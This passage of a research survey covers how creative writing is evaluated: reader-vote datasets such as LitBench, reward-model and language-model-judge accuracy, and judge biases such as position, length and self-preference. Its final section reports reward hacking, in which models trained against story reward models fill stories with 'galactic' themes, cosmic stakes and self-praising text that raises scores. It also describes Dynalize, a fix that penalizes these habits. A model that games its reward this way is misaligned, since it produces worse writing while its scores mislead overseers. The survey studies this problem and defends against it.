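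Reading time has similar problems. It rises with length, and a reader who lingers over a sentence may be admiring it or struggling to understand it. Reading time can also fail to reflect differences that readers report, as Abel found with AI labels.

A publisher that selects serial novels by completion rate has to decide which readers to count. If 10,000 people start a novel, 1,000 reach chapter 20 and 900 finish, the completion rate is 90% among those who reached chapter 20 but 9% among those who started. The higher rate covers only people who had already shown that they liked the book, while the lower one includes people who gave up for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as having chosen the wrong genre.

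Blind public voting, on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, avoids some of these problems because both outputs get equal exposure and neither benefits from a famous name. The ranking still depends on who votes. General readers and MFA-trained readers, for example, would rank the prompted AI excerpts and human excerpts from Chakrabarty and colleagues' study in opposite orders.

Votes in open contests also depend on how many people read an entry. The largely AI-generated fantasy novel that won AlphaPolis's Reader's Choice award in 2025 had to attract readers as well as please them.

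Total sales or streams of AI-made work would be even harder to interpret, because one person can use a model to release work in bulk. Ten thousand songs with 100 streams each add up to a million streams, the same as a modest hit, even if nobody plays any of them twice.

### Correcting for exposure

If a platform records what each visitor saw, a developer can estimate how a story would have done if everyone had seen it. The usual method weights each response by 1/p, where p is the probability that a visitor saw the story. Suppose 80% of 10,000 visitors see a story at the top of a page and 400 of them vote for it, while 10% see another story further down and 100 vote for it. The corrected totals are

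400 / 0.8 = 500 and 100 / 0.1 = 1,000

The story with a quarter of the votes therefore has twice the appeal. The correction assumes that a random set of readers saw each story, as when a site shuffles the order. If only fans of a genre scroll down to a story, multiplying their votes by ten exaggerates its appeal to everyone else. Large weights also magnify random variation in the votes, and the correction can't be used for a story that nobody saw, because it has no votes.

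A platform can reduce social influence by hiding vote counts until people have voted. A developer can adjust for changes in audience by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of reader, so that a prizewinner and a finalist have comparable audiences. This weighting works only if some readers of each kind have read both books.

Corrections cannot remove the effect of earlier exposure on readers' tastes. Cutting's adult participants had seen reproductions of certain paintings for years, and shuffling the pairs in an experiment would not undo that. Showing them the rarer paintings more often changed their history of exposure but did not make it neutral, and no amount of exposure can show what people would like without any.

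Correcting for exposure also doesn't settle whether a developer should train on enjoyment or literary standing. Even if every reader had come across a classic equally often, Goodreads users might still give it 3.7 stars and vote it onto a list of the century's best books.

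## Reward models trained on readers' choices between stories

Upvotes on a story forum have the same weakness as sales and downloads, because people can vote only for stories they have seen. LitBench, the dataset that includes the shampoo story and the asylum story, is an attempt to filter Reddit's votes so that they mostly reflect what readers liked. Several research groups have since trained reward models on it.

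### From upvotes to labels

Fein and colleagues drew on r/WritingPrompts, which has 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories. They discarded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (the word pieces that language models read). They then paired stories written for the same prompt and filtered the pairs:

- The winner's lead had to be at least 25% of its own votes, so every winner has at least 14.
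- The winner had to be the later post. Earlier posts have more time to collect votes, so a later story that wins has overcome a disadvantage.
- Winners could not be longer than losers on the whole. After the other filters, the longer story still won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer.

The timing rule may have caused part of the length imbalance, since longer stories take longer to write. The final dataset has 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onward.

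These filters remove only some of the noise in the votes. If 24 people chose between two stories by tossing coins, they would split 14 to 10 or more unevenly about 54% of the time, so the closest pairs carry little information. The timing rule doesn't remove luck either, because a late story that happens to get a few quick votes may attract more readers as a result.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to find out what readers preferred. The winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. The losers tended to be dry or hard to follow, like a science-fiction story with too many characters and a rapidly shifting point of view. Bad grammar rarely separated winners from losers.

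To measure the filters' effect, the researchers trained small reward models on less filtered data. Accuracy on the test pairs leveled off at about 65% without the timing rule and 70% without length balancing, although these training sets had 395,000 pairs or more. The model trained without length balancing usually preferred the longer story. The test pairs had gone through the same filters, so the comparison favors models trained on filtered data. For example, a model that always picks the longer story would be right on 65% of pairs before length balancing but only 50% after it.

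### Scoring one story or comparing two

Fein and colleagues trained two types of reward model. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores one story at a time. A generative reward model reads two stories and writes "A" or "B" to choose between them.

Bradley–Terry models need less computation to rank many stories because they score each story separately. They can rank 64 stories in 64 readings, whereas a generative model would need 2,016 comparisons to cover every pair. A generative model can also give inconsistent answers, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, or changing its choice when the stories swap places. Its advantage is that it can compare the two stories directly.

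Both types of reward model agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language-model judge at the time, agreed on 73% without training on the dataset. With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error is under 2 points, so chance does not explain the gap.

Accuracy fell to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained a generative model to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations and give its reasoning before its verdict. They concluded that reasoning adds noise to judgments of stories. Later evidence suggests that the problem was the imitation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained small models to match the verdicts of a larger one that had learned from LitBench's votes. One small model matched 60% of these verdicts before training, 65% after imitating another model's reasoning, and 83% after reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning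 when it led to the larger model's verdict. At every size tested, models trained to reason through reinforcement learning were more accurate than models trained to answer immediately, but they were usually less useful as rewards for training a writer.

The 83% measures how often the small model agreed with the larger model, so it is not a record for predicting readers' choices. The larger model agreed with readers' votes only 79% of the time. If the two models' errors were independent, the small model would agree with the votes about 69% of the time.

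The highest published figure as of late 2026 is 80.7%, from *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its generative model first writes criteria to suit the prompt, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, then picks the better story. The caption to the results calls this figure agreement with proprietary language models, but the scores listed for comparison are LitBench's own figures for agreement with votes, so the 80.7% is almost certainly agreement with votes too.

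General-purpose reward models do much worse. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six that anyone can download, and they scored between 57% and 70%.

| Model | Method | Agreement with LitBench's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Writes criteria, then compares | 81% |
| Raychev and colleagues, 32 billion | Compares | 79% (on 1,000 pairs held out from the training set) |
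| Fein and colleagues, 8 billion | Scores each story | 78% |
| Fein and colleagues, 7 billion | Compares | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Explains, then compares; no training on LitBench | 73% |
| Fein and colleagues, reasoning version | Explains, then compares | 72% |
| Six general-purpose reward models | Various | 57–70% |

Fein and colleagues also checked whether a model trained on human stories could judge AI ones. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the Bradley–Terry model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. They showed each pair to 10 to 13 readers, drawn from a group of 46 general readers from the US and UK. The readers preferred the model's top choice 57% of the time and its bottom choice 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at the same task.

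This difference is small for stories at opposite extremes. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, yet the readers' preference is a lead of only 0.33 points (the logarithm of 57/41) on the Bradley–Terry scale. The AI stories may have differed little in quality, or these readers may have had different tastes from Reddit's voters.

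### A benchmark with fewer easy cues

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test whether models can recognize better writing when neither text has obvious faults. Two creative writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every task. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt.

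Annotators from a professional service then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. They had passed a test in critiquing texts and trained for eight hours. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths were not too different. The benchmark has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

Seven reward models averaged 58.2% on these pairs, and 14 language-model judges averaged 53.9%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative reward model that reasons before it answers, had the best result, 81.8% in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging creative work may require explicit reasoning, but their evidence comes largely from this one model. Two other models from the same family also reason first, and they scored between 50% and 63%. Language-model judges built for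 reasoning did no better than the other judges.

The difference from LitBench's 78% comes largely from which models the researchers tested. Fein and colleagues trained their reward models on tens of thousands of pairs from the same forum as the test pairs. Ying and colleagues tested ready-made reward models, including one built for mathematics. Similar models get closer scores on the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues measured 65% on LitBench for a 14-billion-parameter model from the RM-R1 family, and one of the same size scored 62.5% on the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench.

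LitBench uses human-written stories labeled by crowd votes, while WritingPreferenceBench uses AI-written texts scored against a written rubric. The latter also includes résumés, meeting minutes and advertisements, so a model could judge fiction well and still do badly overall.

WritingPreferenceBench does not fully remove differences in length. The winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). A model that scores longer texts higher may therefore still have an advantage.

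Ying and colleagues also emphasize how much each model's accuracy varies by genre. For example, the mathematics model scored only 18.2% on Chinese poetry, but the percentages in that column suggest that it got two right out of just 11 pairs. Random guessing would give a score at least this far from 50%, in either direction, 6.5% of the time. With 21 models tested, one or two such results would be expected from luck alone. Two of the reward models also have identical scores in seven of the eight English genres, which is probably a copying error.

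### Pairs made without asking readers

Human comparisons are expensive, so Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, assembled about 100,000 training pairs mostly by automatic means:

- About 6,000 pairs match two human stories of a similar kind from Douban, a Chinese website. GPT-4o wrote a premise that fits both, and the more widely read story wins.
- About 30,000 set a human story against a language model's rewrite of it, which might change the ending or the emotional tone. The human version wins.
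- About 10,000 contain two machine-written stories. One model saw part of a human original and the other did not, and the story from the model that saw it wins.
- The rest are also machine-written. Either another language model picked the winner, or the larger model's story won automatically.

Only the Douban pairs record what readers did. For the rewrites and the stories guided by human originals, the researchers checked their assumption about which version was better on just 20 examples of each.

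A reward model trained on pairs of human and machine-written stories can learn a shortcut. If the human version is always labeled better, the model can rank every pair correctly by recognizing machine prose, without learning anything about plot or character. Some of the rewriting instructions asked for more poetic language or richer inner conflict, but the resulting stories were still labeled worse. Once the model ranks these pairs correctly by a wide margin, the Bradley–Terry loss is close to zero, so further training on them does little to teach it subtler distinctions.

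Xia and colleagues ran into this problem in their first attempt, which paired human-written story continuations with machine-written ones. Training converged quickly, but the model scored below 30% on a test where guessing gives 25%. They blamed superficial differences in language between the human and machine texts, and switched to pairs in which a machine wrote both versions.

But their explanation is incomplete. A human story is the right answer to 45% of the test questions, so a model that detected human writing perfectly and guessed on the rest would have scored about 59%. The first model must have learned something narrower, such as quirks of the stories and models in its training data.

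The final reward model may still rely partly on a shortcut. Xia and colleagues suspect that it treats uneven sentence length, which is typical of human prose, as a sign of quality. A statistical measure of unusually short and long sentences was 12% higher for the stories it picked than for the correct answers.

Xia and colleagues' test, StoryRMB, has 1,133 questions, each asking for the best of four stories. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%, and several reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Xia and colleagues' own best model reached 75.0%. This score can't be compared directly with LitBench's 78%, because picking the best of four stories is harder than picking the better of two. If a model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule extended to four options, and it is equally likely to pick each of the three wrong answers, 75% on four stories corresponds to 90%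 on pairs.

StoryRMB's answers depend more on language models than LitBench's do. Where a person wrote one of the four stories, the researchers presumed that it was the best and asked annotators to confirm this. For most of the other questions, four language models ranked the stories before an annotator checked the order. A standard method of prompting a language model to grade stories picked the right answer to 94% of the questions with only machine-written stories, but 54% of those with a human-written one. Readers seldom agree with one another 94% of the time, so the answers to the machine-only questions may largely reflect what language models favor. Across the whole test, the prompting method's score works out to about 76%, slightly above the trained reward model's.

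A separate experiment gives better evidence that the training worked. Annotators ranked 16 AI stories for each of about 100 premises, and several reward models each picked one story per premise. Xia and colleagues' models picked a story that annotators ranked below the other model's pick in fewer than 30% of the comparisons.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

A model with an accuracy of 78% has fewer than 22 percentage points left to gain when readers disagree. If 70% of readers prefer one story, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can be right about at most 70% of them.

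The agreement between readers sets limits on this ceiling. If a share p of readers prefers the more popular story in a pair, two random readers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If readers agree on a fraction a of all choices, the highest possible accuracy for individual readers lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The lower limit applies if readers are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper limit applies if the majority is the same size on every pair. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, MFA-trained readers agreed on the quality of about 77% of prompted pairs and general readers on about 55%. The ceiling is between 77% and 87% for the MFA-trained readers and between 55% and 66% for the general readers, so no reward model that ignores who is reading could predict the general readers' choices with 78% accuracy.

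LitBench's models can reach 78% accuracy because they predict a pooled vote instead of one person's choice. If 60% of readers prefer story A, a model that picks A agrees with only 60% of individual readers, but A wins about 98% of the time when 101 readers vote. A model could therefore predict the result of almost every vote even if four in ten readers preferred the other story. An accuracy of 78% on LitBench does not mean that 78% of readers will prefer the higher-scoring story.

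The highest accuracy a model can reach when predicting pooled votes depends on luck and exposure, and nobody has measured this ceiling for LitBench. Researchers could measure it by showing the same stories to separate groups of voters, as the Music Lab experiment did with songs. If two groups voting independently picked the same winner 68% of the time, and each was equally likely to be wrong, each would be right 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A perfect model would then score 80%, about the same as the best models now.

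Results from models of different sizes are consistent with an accuracy ceiling not far above 80%. Wei and colleagues' models scored 72.8%, 77.6%, 79.6% and 80.7% as they grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, so each increase in size helped less than the one before. Raychev and colleagues' much larger model reached 79%. But all these models learned from the same dataset, and better data might raise accuracy further.

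### From Reddit's voters to other readers

No reward model can match every audience, because some audiences rank the same writing in opposite orders. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, MFA-trained readers judging quality chose Claude's prompted excerpts over human ones 43% of the time and GPT-4o's 19% of the time. General readers liked GPT-4o's best.

An individual's preferences can also differ greatly from the group's. *SlopBench* (2026) describes a study in which Garbacea and colleagues estimated separate Bradley–Terry rankings of chatbots for 115 people who had voted on a public leaderboard. On average, a person's ranking correlated at only 0.04 with the overall one. Part of this is probably noise, since individual rankings are based on far fewer votes, and the correlation rose to 0.43 with Elo ratings, another way of turning votes into rankings. These people were also comparing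 chatbots in general, not stories.

The most direct evidence of transfer for LitBench is the 57% to 41% preference among general readers. It suggests that some of what Reddit's voters like also appeals to other people, but these readers had no literary training, so the result doesn't show whether expert readers would agree. This missing evidence matters because developers can already use LitBench's reward model to train writing models, as Baldo and colleagues did.

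A direct test would run that reward model on story pairs judged by experts, such as the 500 pairs labeled by professional screenwriters in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026). The test would also need to measure how often screenwriters agree with one another, since a score of 65% would be poor if they agreed on 90% of pairs but close to the best possible if they agreed on 55%.

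## Language models as judges of creative writing

Researchers ask a general-purpose language model to pick the better of two stories or to score a single story. This takes only a prompt, rather than the tens of thousands of labeled pairs needed to train a reward model for stories. Researchers use the model's answers to rank writing models, and some developers also use them as a reward in training.

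### Scores, comparisons and display order

The simplest judge scores one text at a time. *WritingBench* (2025), a benchmark for generated writing, gives its judge the task, the response and a list of criteria, and asks for a whole-number score from 1 to 10 with reasons that cite specific passages. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra rated texts from 1 to 5 on craft, structure, originality, genre and characterization. They also marked whether each text met the task's requirements.

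Other judges compare two texts, which EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes as easier for a model than giving numerical scores. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, used a format that works even for a base model, which can't follow instructions. They gave the model a writing prompt, two stories labeled A and B, and then the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response". They recorded the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next word.

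Many judges favor either the first or the second story in a pair, so researchers show each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge gives story X a lead of 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale, but adds 2 points for whichever story comes first. It will choose X 95% of the time when X comes first (a lead of 3 points) and 27% of the time when X comes second (a deficit of 1 point). The average is 61%, which understates the judge's preference, since a 1-point lead should give 73%. Averaging the leads (3 and −1) instead of the probabilities gives the correct 1-point lead. If the judge reports only which story it prefers, X usually wins once and loses once, so the result is a tie despite the judge's preference for X.

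### How EQ-Bench Creative Writing ranks models

EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a widely used leaderboard, combines scores with comparisons. According to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation, each model writes 96 texts, three for each of 32 prompts. The prompts deliberately call for things that language models do badly, such as humor, romance, physical space and unusual first-person narrators. In the previous version, the judge could no longer tell the best models apart.

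The judge, a Claude model, scores each text against a rubric, and these scores set the writing model's starting rating. The judge then compares the writing model's texts with those of similarly rated models on nine criteria. Six cover broad qualities, such as insight into character, originality and coherence, and the other three penalize clichés, showy vocabulary and too much metaphor. The judge marks the size of each win with one to five plus signs, and a version of the Glicko rating system, which is related to the Elo system used in chess, gives bigger wins more weight. The comparisons continue until the ratings settle. Two models fix the scale, with DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 points and the much smaller ministral-3b at 200.

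The benchmark cuts every text to 4,000 characters so that longer ones gain no advantage. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the benchmark also has measures against position bias. The benchmark does not correct for the judge favoring its own writing. Its ratings correlate at 0.77 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models may write better, but the correlation means a high rating is not evidence of creativity alone.

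The results also depend on the judge. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used three judges to compare a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a version they had trained to write fiction. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained version in 69% of comparisons, DeepSeek V3.2 in 65% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 59%. Although Claude preferred the trained version in comparisons, its rubric scores slightly favored the original, which scored 40.8 to the trained version's 40.0.

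The size of a lead on the leaderboard is easy to misread. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained version gained 577 points. In ordinary Elo ratings, a 577-point lead means winning about 97% of comparisons, not 69%. The extra weight for bigger wins probably explains part of the difference.

### Agreement with readers

In 2024, *Art or Artifice?* found that language models' grades on its 14-item creativity test barely correlated with experts' grades. The models it tested are now several generations old. Newer evidence comes from different tests, so it doesn't directly measure how much models have improved as judges.

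Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested seven models, one of them both with and without reasoning, on a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. They showed each pair in both orders and compared the models' verdicts with those of the benchmark's trained annotators. Average agreement was 58%, only slightly above the 54% that an earlier set of judges averaged on the full benchmark. Giving the judges a rubric did not change the average.

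Part of the problem is display order. A judge that picks the same position in both orders is right exactly once, so such pairs add nothing beyond chance. Removing them shows how often each judge was right when it stuck to its choice:

| Judge | Agreed with annotators | Verdict changed with order | Agreed on the remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 62% | 16% | 64% |
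| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 62% of pairs when the order was switched, but it agreed with the annotators on 72 of the 100 pairs where its verdict stayed the same. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge but did little better than chance, so consistency does not guarantee agreement with the annotators. A developer could discard the verdicts that change with order, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash that would remove most of the pairs. These samples are small, with a margin of error of about 9 points for the 72%, and stronger models released since may do better.

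A model's scores can agree more closely with readers' ratings when those ratings are averaged across many readers. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate science-fiction stories of about 300 words three times each on five criteria, from 0 to 5. The averaged scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.69 with the average ratings of nine students. However, all the stories came from one system, and none of the raters was a professional writer.

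### Finding original phrases

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify the phrases that expert readers find creative in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They recruited 26 professional writers through MFA programs and among published authors with master's degrees in writing or literature. The writers read passages of about 400 words, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half written by two versions of the language model OLMo. A selected expression counted as creative if the writers judged that it made sense on its own, fitted the context and seemed original.

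The study mainly tested a common automatic measure that treats a phrase as novel if its word sequences are rare in a huge collection of text. Rarer phrases were more likely to be creative, but the writers did not judge about 91% of the rarest quarter to be creative. In a small follow-up with newer models, GPT-5 had a character pray "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a rare phrase that did not fit its context. A human author's phrase about "the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" scored low on rarity, but a writer found it vivid and foreboding.

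Language models did better than chance at finding the expressions the writers had marked. Saakyan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked expressions a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct. GPT-5, given a few examples, scored 41 out of 100 for original expressions, compared with 10 for random picks. For expressions that did not fit the context, it scored 14, compared with 2 for random picks. A score of 100 isn't a realistic target because it would require matching every writer's personal judgment.

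The researchers then counted the expressions per word that GPT-5 had picked out as original or ill-fitting in each passage, and used these rates to predict which of two passages people would prefer. The odds ratios here measure how a passage's odds of being preferred change as one of these rates rises, not how AI writing compares with human writing.

| Whose preferences | More original expressions | More ill-fitting expressions |
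|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | OR 1.88 (p = 0.014) | No clear effect (p = 0.83) |
| General readers | OR 1.24 (p = 0.054) | OR 0.77 (p = 0.020) |

The judge's originality counts predicted the experts' preferences and perhaps the general readers' too, although the latter result narrowly missed statistical significance. Its counts of ill-fitting expressions predicted only the general readers' preferences. Saakyan and colleagues suggest that experts and general readers may disagree about which expressions don't fit.

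The data don't establish such a difference. The experts' p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5 for their odds ratio, and the general readers' 0.77 falls within it. The two groups also read different material. The experts compared MFA-trained writers' imitations of established authors with AI imitations of the same authors, while the general readers, who were Chatbot Arena users, compared two AI texts. Human passages had more creative expressions in the main study, and expert readers tend to prefer human writing to prompted AI writing. The originality count may therefore have predicted the experts' choices partly by indicating which passage was human. Asking experts to compare pairs of AI passages would remove this problem.

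### How training changes a writer and a judge

Training makes models' writing more predictable, and it could also make them prefer predictable writing. A judge with that preference would penalize a model for becoming more original. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO, and OLMo-2 through a final stage of reinforcement learning.

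At each stage, the models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured each story's predictability by its average surprisal under another model, where a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. When the other family's base model was used for scoring, average surprisal was 7–9% lower for stories from OLMo-2's trained stages than for those from its base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24–25%.

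Every stage then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders. For each judge, the researchers fitted the equation

P(chooses x) = a + b · (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c · (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means that the judge tends to choose the more predictable story when length is held fixed. When the models were asked which story was better, OLMo-2's b fell from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 in the final one. The stories in an average pair differed in surprise by 0.40, so this raised the probability of choosing the more predictable story by only about half a percentage point. Zephyr's b rose from 0.024 to 0.076.

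These results do not rule out a small shift in taste. The study used only ten prompts, and the upper 95% bound on the increase in preference for the more predictable story is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model had a preference of only about 2.6 points, so the preference could have doubled without the study detecting it. Every pair also contained stories from two different training stages, so it is hard to separate a preference for predictability from a preference for the writing of more heavily trained models.

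Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to solve this by using one model to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. The stories became less predictable, but some no longer made sense. In one, a river had not existed for centuries and yet was missing from a map. When they instead chose the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories, some of those were broken too. The two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs when they read them without knowing which story was which, so a judge that prefers predictable stories might be right.

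Training had clearer effects on how the judges responded to length and display order. When the question was which story was more creative, doubling a story's length barely changed its chance of being chosen by OLMo-2's base model, but raised it by about 7 percentage points with the final model. For Zephyr, the effect rose from about 8 points to 14. When the question was which story was better, training again strengthened Zephyr's preference for longer stories, but led OLMo-2 to favor shorter ones. A developer therefore can't correct for length without checking the particular judge and question. Training also increased the effect of display order on the creativity question. Reversing the order changed the probabilities by 0.15 on average for both base models, but by 0.37 for OLMo-2's final model and 0.21 for Zephyr's.

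### When "more creative" stops working as a question

Before relying on any of these judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether they could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. When asked which was more creative, the OLMo-2 base model chose the real story 95% of the time and the Zephyr base model 88%. All of the trained models failed. OLMo-2's three trained stages chose the real story 47–48% of the time, mostly because they answered "A" regardless of which text came first. Zephyr chose it 40% of the time after DPO and 13% after SFT.

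Every model passed when asked which text was better, choosing the real story at least 88% of the time. A coding error made the question read "The more better response", but the two SFT models also passed when the grammar was corrected. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that Zephyr's SFT model treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text had any value. The standard definition of creativity requires value as well as novelty.

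Changing the word did not fix another weakness in the judges. When asked to choose the better response to a prompt, none of them reliably preferred a story written for that prompt over one written for a different prompt. Their accuracy was between 50% and 70%.

These are small models from two families, and the much larger judges on public leaderboards may not fail in the same ways. But a developer can easily test a judge before trusting its answers, by scrambling a few dozen stories or swapping their prompts.

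### Self-preference and familiar text

Other studies, as Nik Khah and Bahreini summarize them, have found that judges do favor familiar writing. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that judges prefer their own output. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced this to predictability, since judges scored easily predicted text higher than human raters did, no matter who wrote it. Tutone and colleagues (2026) found that a judge of creative writing preferred typical AI style to the unpredictability of human stories.

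A judge may score its own writing highly because the writing is better, so it is important to compare its scores with human ratings. In the science-fiction experiment, GPT-4o gave its highest scores to stories by GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suspected self-preference, partly because those stories scored lower on automatic measures of novelty. However, the other writing models were much smaller, and the students rated stories by only one of them, so GPT-4o's scores could reflect bias, better writing or both.

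These findings are compatible with the small changes in OLMo-2 and Zephyr, because the earlier work measured what finished judges prefer, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much training changes that preference. OLMo-2's base model already favored predictable text, so a judge can have this preference without further training adding to it. Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment also could not detect self-preference, because no judge read stories from its own model family. Nor could it detect a preference for AI style over human style, because all the stories were written by AI.

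Developers have to treat these biases differently. A fixed bonus for text from the judge's own model distorts a leaderboard, but it cancels out when both texts come from that model, as does the penalty for AI authorship. A bias toward predictable text still affects that comparison, because one text is usually more predictable than the other. Training can magnify even a small bias of this kind. If a judge chooses the more predictable of two equally good stories 52.7% of the time, the optimal policy with β at 0.1 would write that story about three times as often as the other.

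## What happens when a model is trained to please a story judge

The optimal policies calculated so far show where training would lead if it ran to completion. Baldo and colleagues recorded what happens during training, using a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters that they trained to write short stories. The reward came from the Bradley–Terry model that Fein and colleagues built from Reddit votes.

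In each training step, the model writes 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores all 512. Training then makes stories that scored above the average for their prompt, which have a positive advantage, more likely and the others less likely. Because the score doesn't show which parts of a story earned it, anything in a high-scoring story, such as sharp dialogue or a spaceship, becomes slightly more likely in later stories. The next step uses new prompts and the updated model. After 200 steps, the model has learned from about 100,000 of its own stories.

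### Why accurate ranking is not enough

A reward model can rank existing stories well and still have a flaw that training exploits. Suppose it overrates stories about space empires, which make up 2% of its test set. If the test stories are paired at random, only about 4% of pairs contain exactly one such story, so the flaw can lower measured accuracy by at most 4 points. But if the model being trained also writes them 2% of the time, 28% of its groups of 16 stories will contain at least one. That story will tend to score above its group's average, so the model will learn to write more like it, and more groups will contain one.

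Training also leads the model to write texts unlike any that readers voted on. The reward model still scores these texts, but there are no reader votes on similar texts to check the scores against.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Writing-Zero* that a reward model that is better at picking the preferred text can train a model to write worse. They built two reward models from Chinese preference data. One gave each text a score and picked the preferred text in 64.7% of creative writing pairs. The other wrote a critique of both texts before scoring them, and picked the preferred text in only 57.5% of pairs. The team then used each reward model to train a copy of the same base model.

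The model trained on the more accurate scorer soon produced some gibberish. Its responses were 45% longer than the other model's and contained seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. It scored 2.83 on the team's own writing test, compared with 3.84 for the other model. But it scored higher on WritingBench (8.87 against 8.29), so the public benchmark did not reveal the problem.

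The training methods differed as well as the reward models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward models. The critic compared each text with a random one from the same group and gave it +1 or −1, so an extreme text earned no more than one that barely won. The team's own test also used a reward model for scoring. When people compared two writing models that had started from a fine-tuned model instead, they preferred the one trained with the critic in 28 cases and the other in 18, with 120 ties, so chance could easily explain the difference.

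### The "galactic" stories

In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, the reward model's scores rose throughout training. But the trained model's rubric score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which a language model also assigns, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The habits also appeared in the reasoning the model wrote before each story. The share of reasoning passages that contained a mention of r/WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts, rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model never scored the reasoning, but the model writes each story as a continuation of it, so rewarding a pattern in the stories can also make it more common in the reasoning.

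The researchers' remedy, Dynalize, adds written penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories, with their scores and labels showing which were above their group's average. It looks for flaws that the high-scoring stories share and describes each one as a penalty. The system keeps a penalty only if the flaw appears in stories for at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. A smaller model then checks every new story against the list, and the reward becomes

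r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · Σ h_j(x, y)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score for story y and prompt x, and h_j is 1 if the story has flaw j and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set λ at 0.5, so a story that scores 12 and has three of the flaws receives 10.5. The system drops a penalty once no sampled story triggers it.

It found 15 flaws in the fiction, including:

- Garbled text, such as stray Chinese characters in the middle of an English sentence (added at step 15).
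- Stakes that grow to cosmic scale, as with a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent (step 40).
- An opponent who gives up their whole position after a short speech, often in tears (step 95).
- A plot that turns into the history of a worldwide movement or nonprofit (step 100).
- A twist revealing that the act the hero feels guilty about secretly saved lives (step 135).

A habit that raises the reward model's score by more than half a point still increases the total reward after the penalty. Training uses only each story's difference from the group's average, so a penalty that applies to all 16 stories cancels out. The system therefore has to catch a habit before it appears in every story. It also can't penalize a habit in advance. In a parallel experiment on counseling, replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as they did without Dynalize, until a penalty explicitly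 covered them.

| Training | Best EQ-Bench score | Average, steps 150–200 | Final | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
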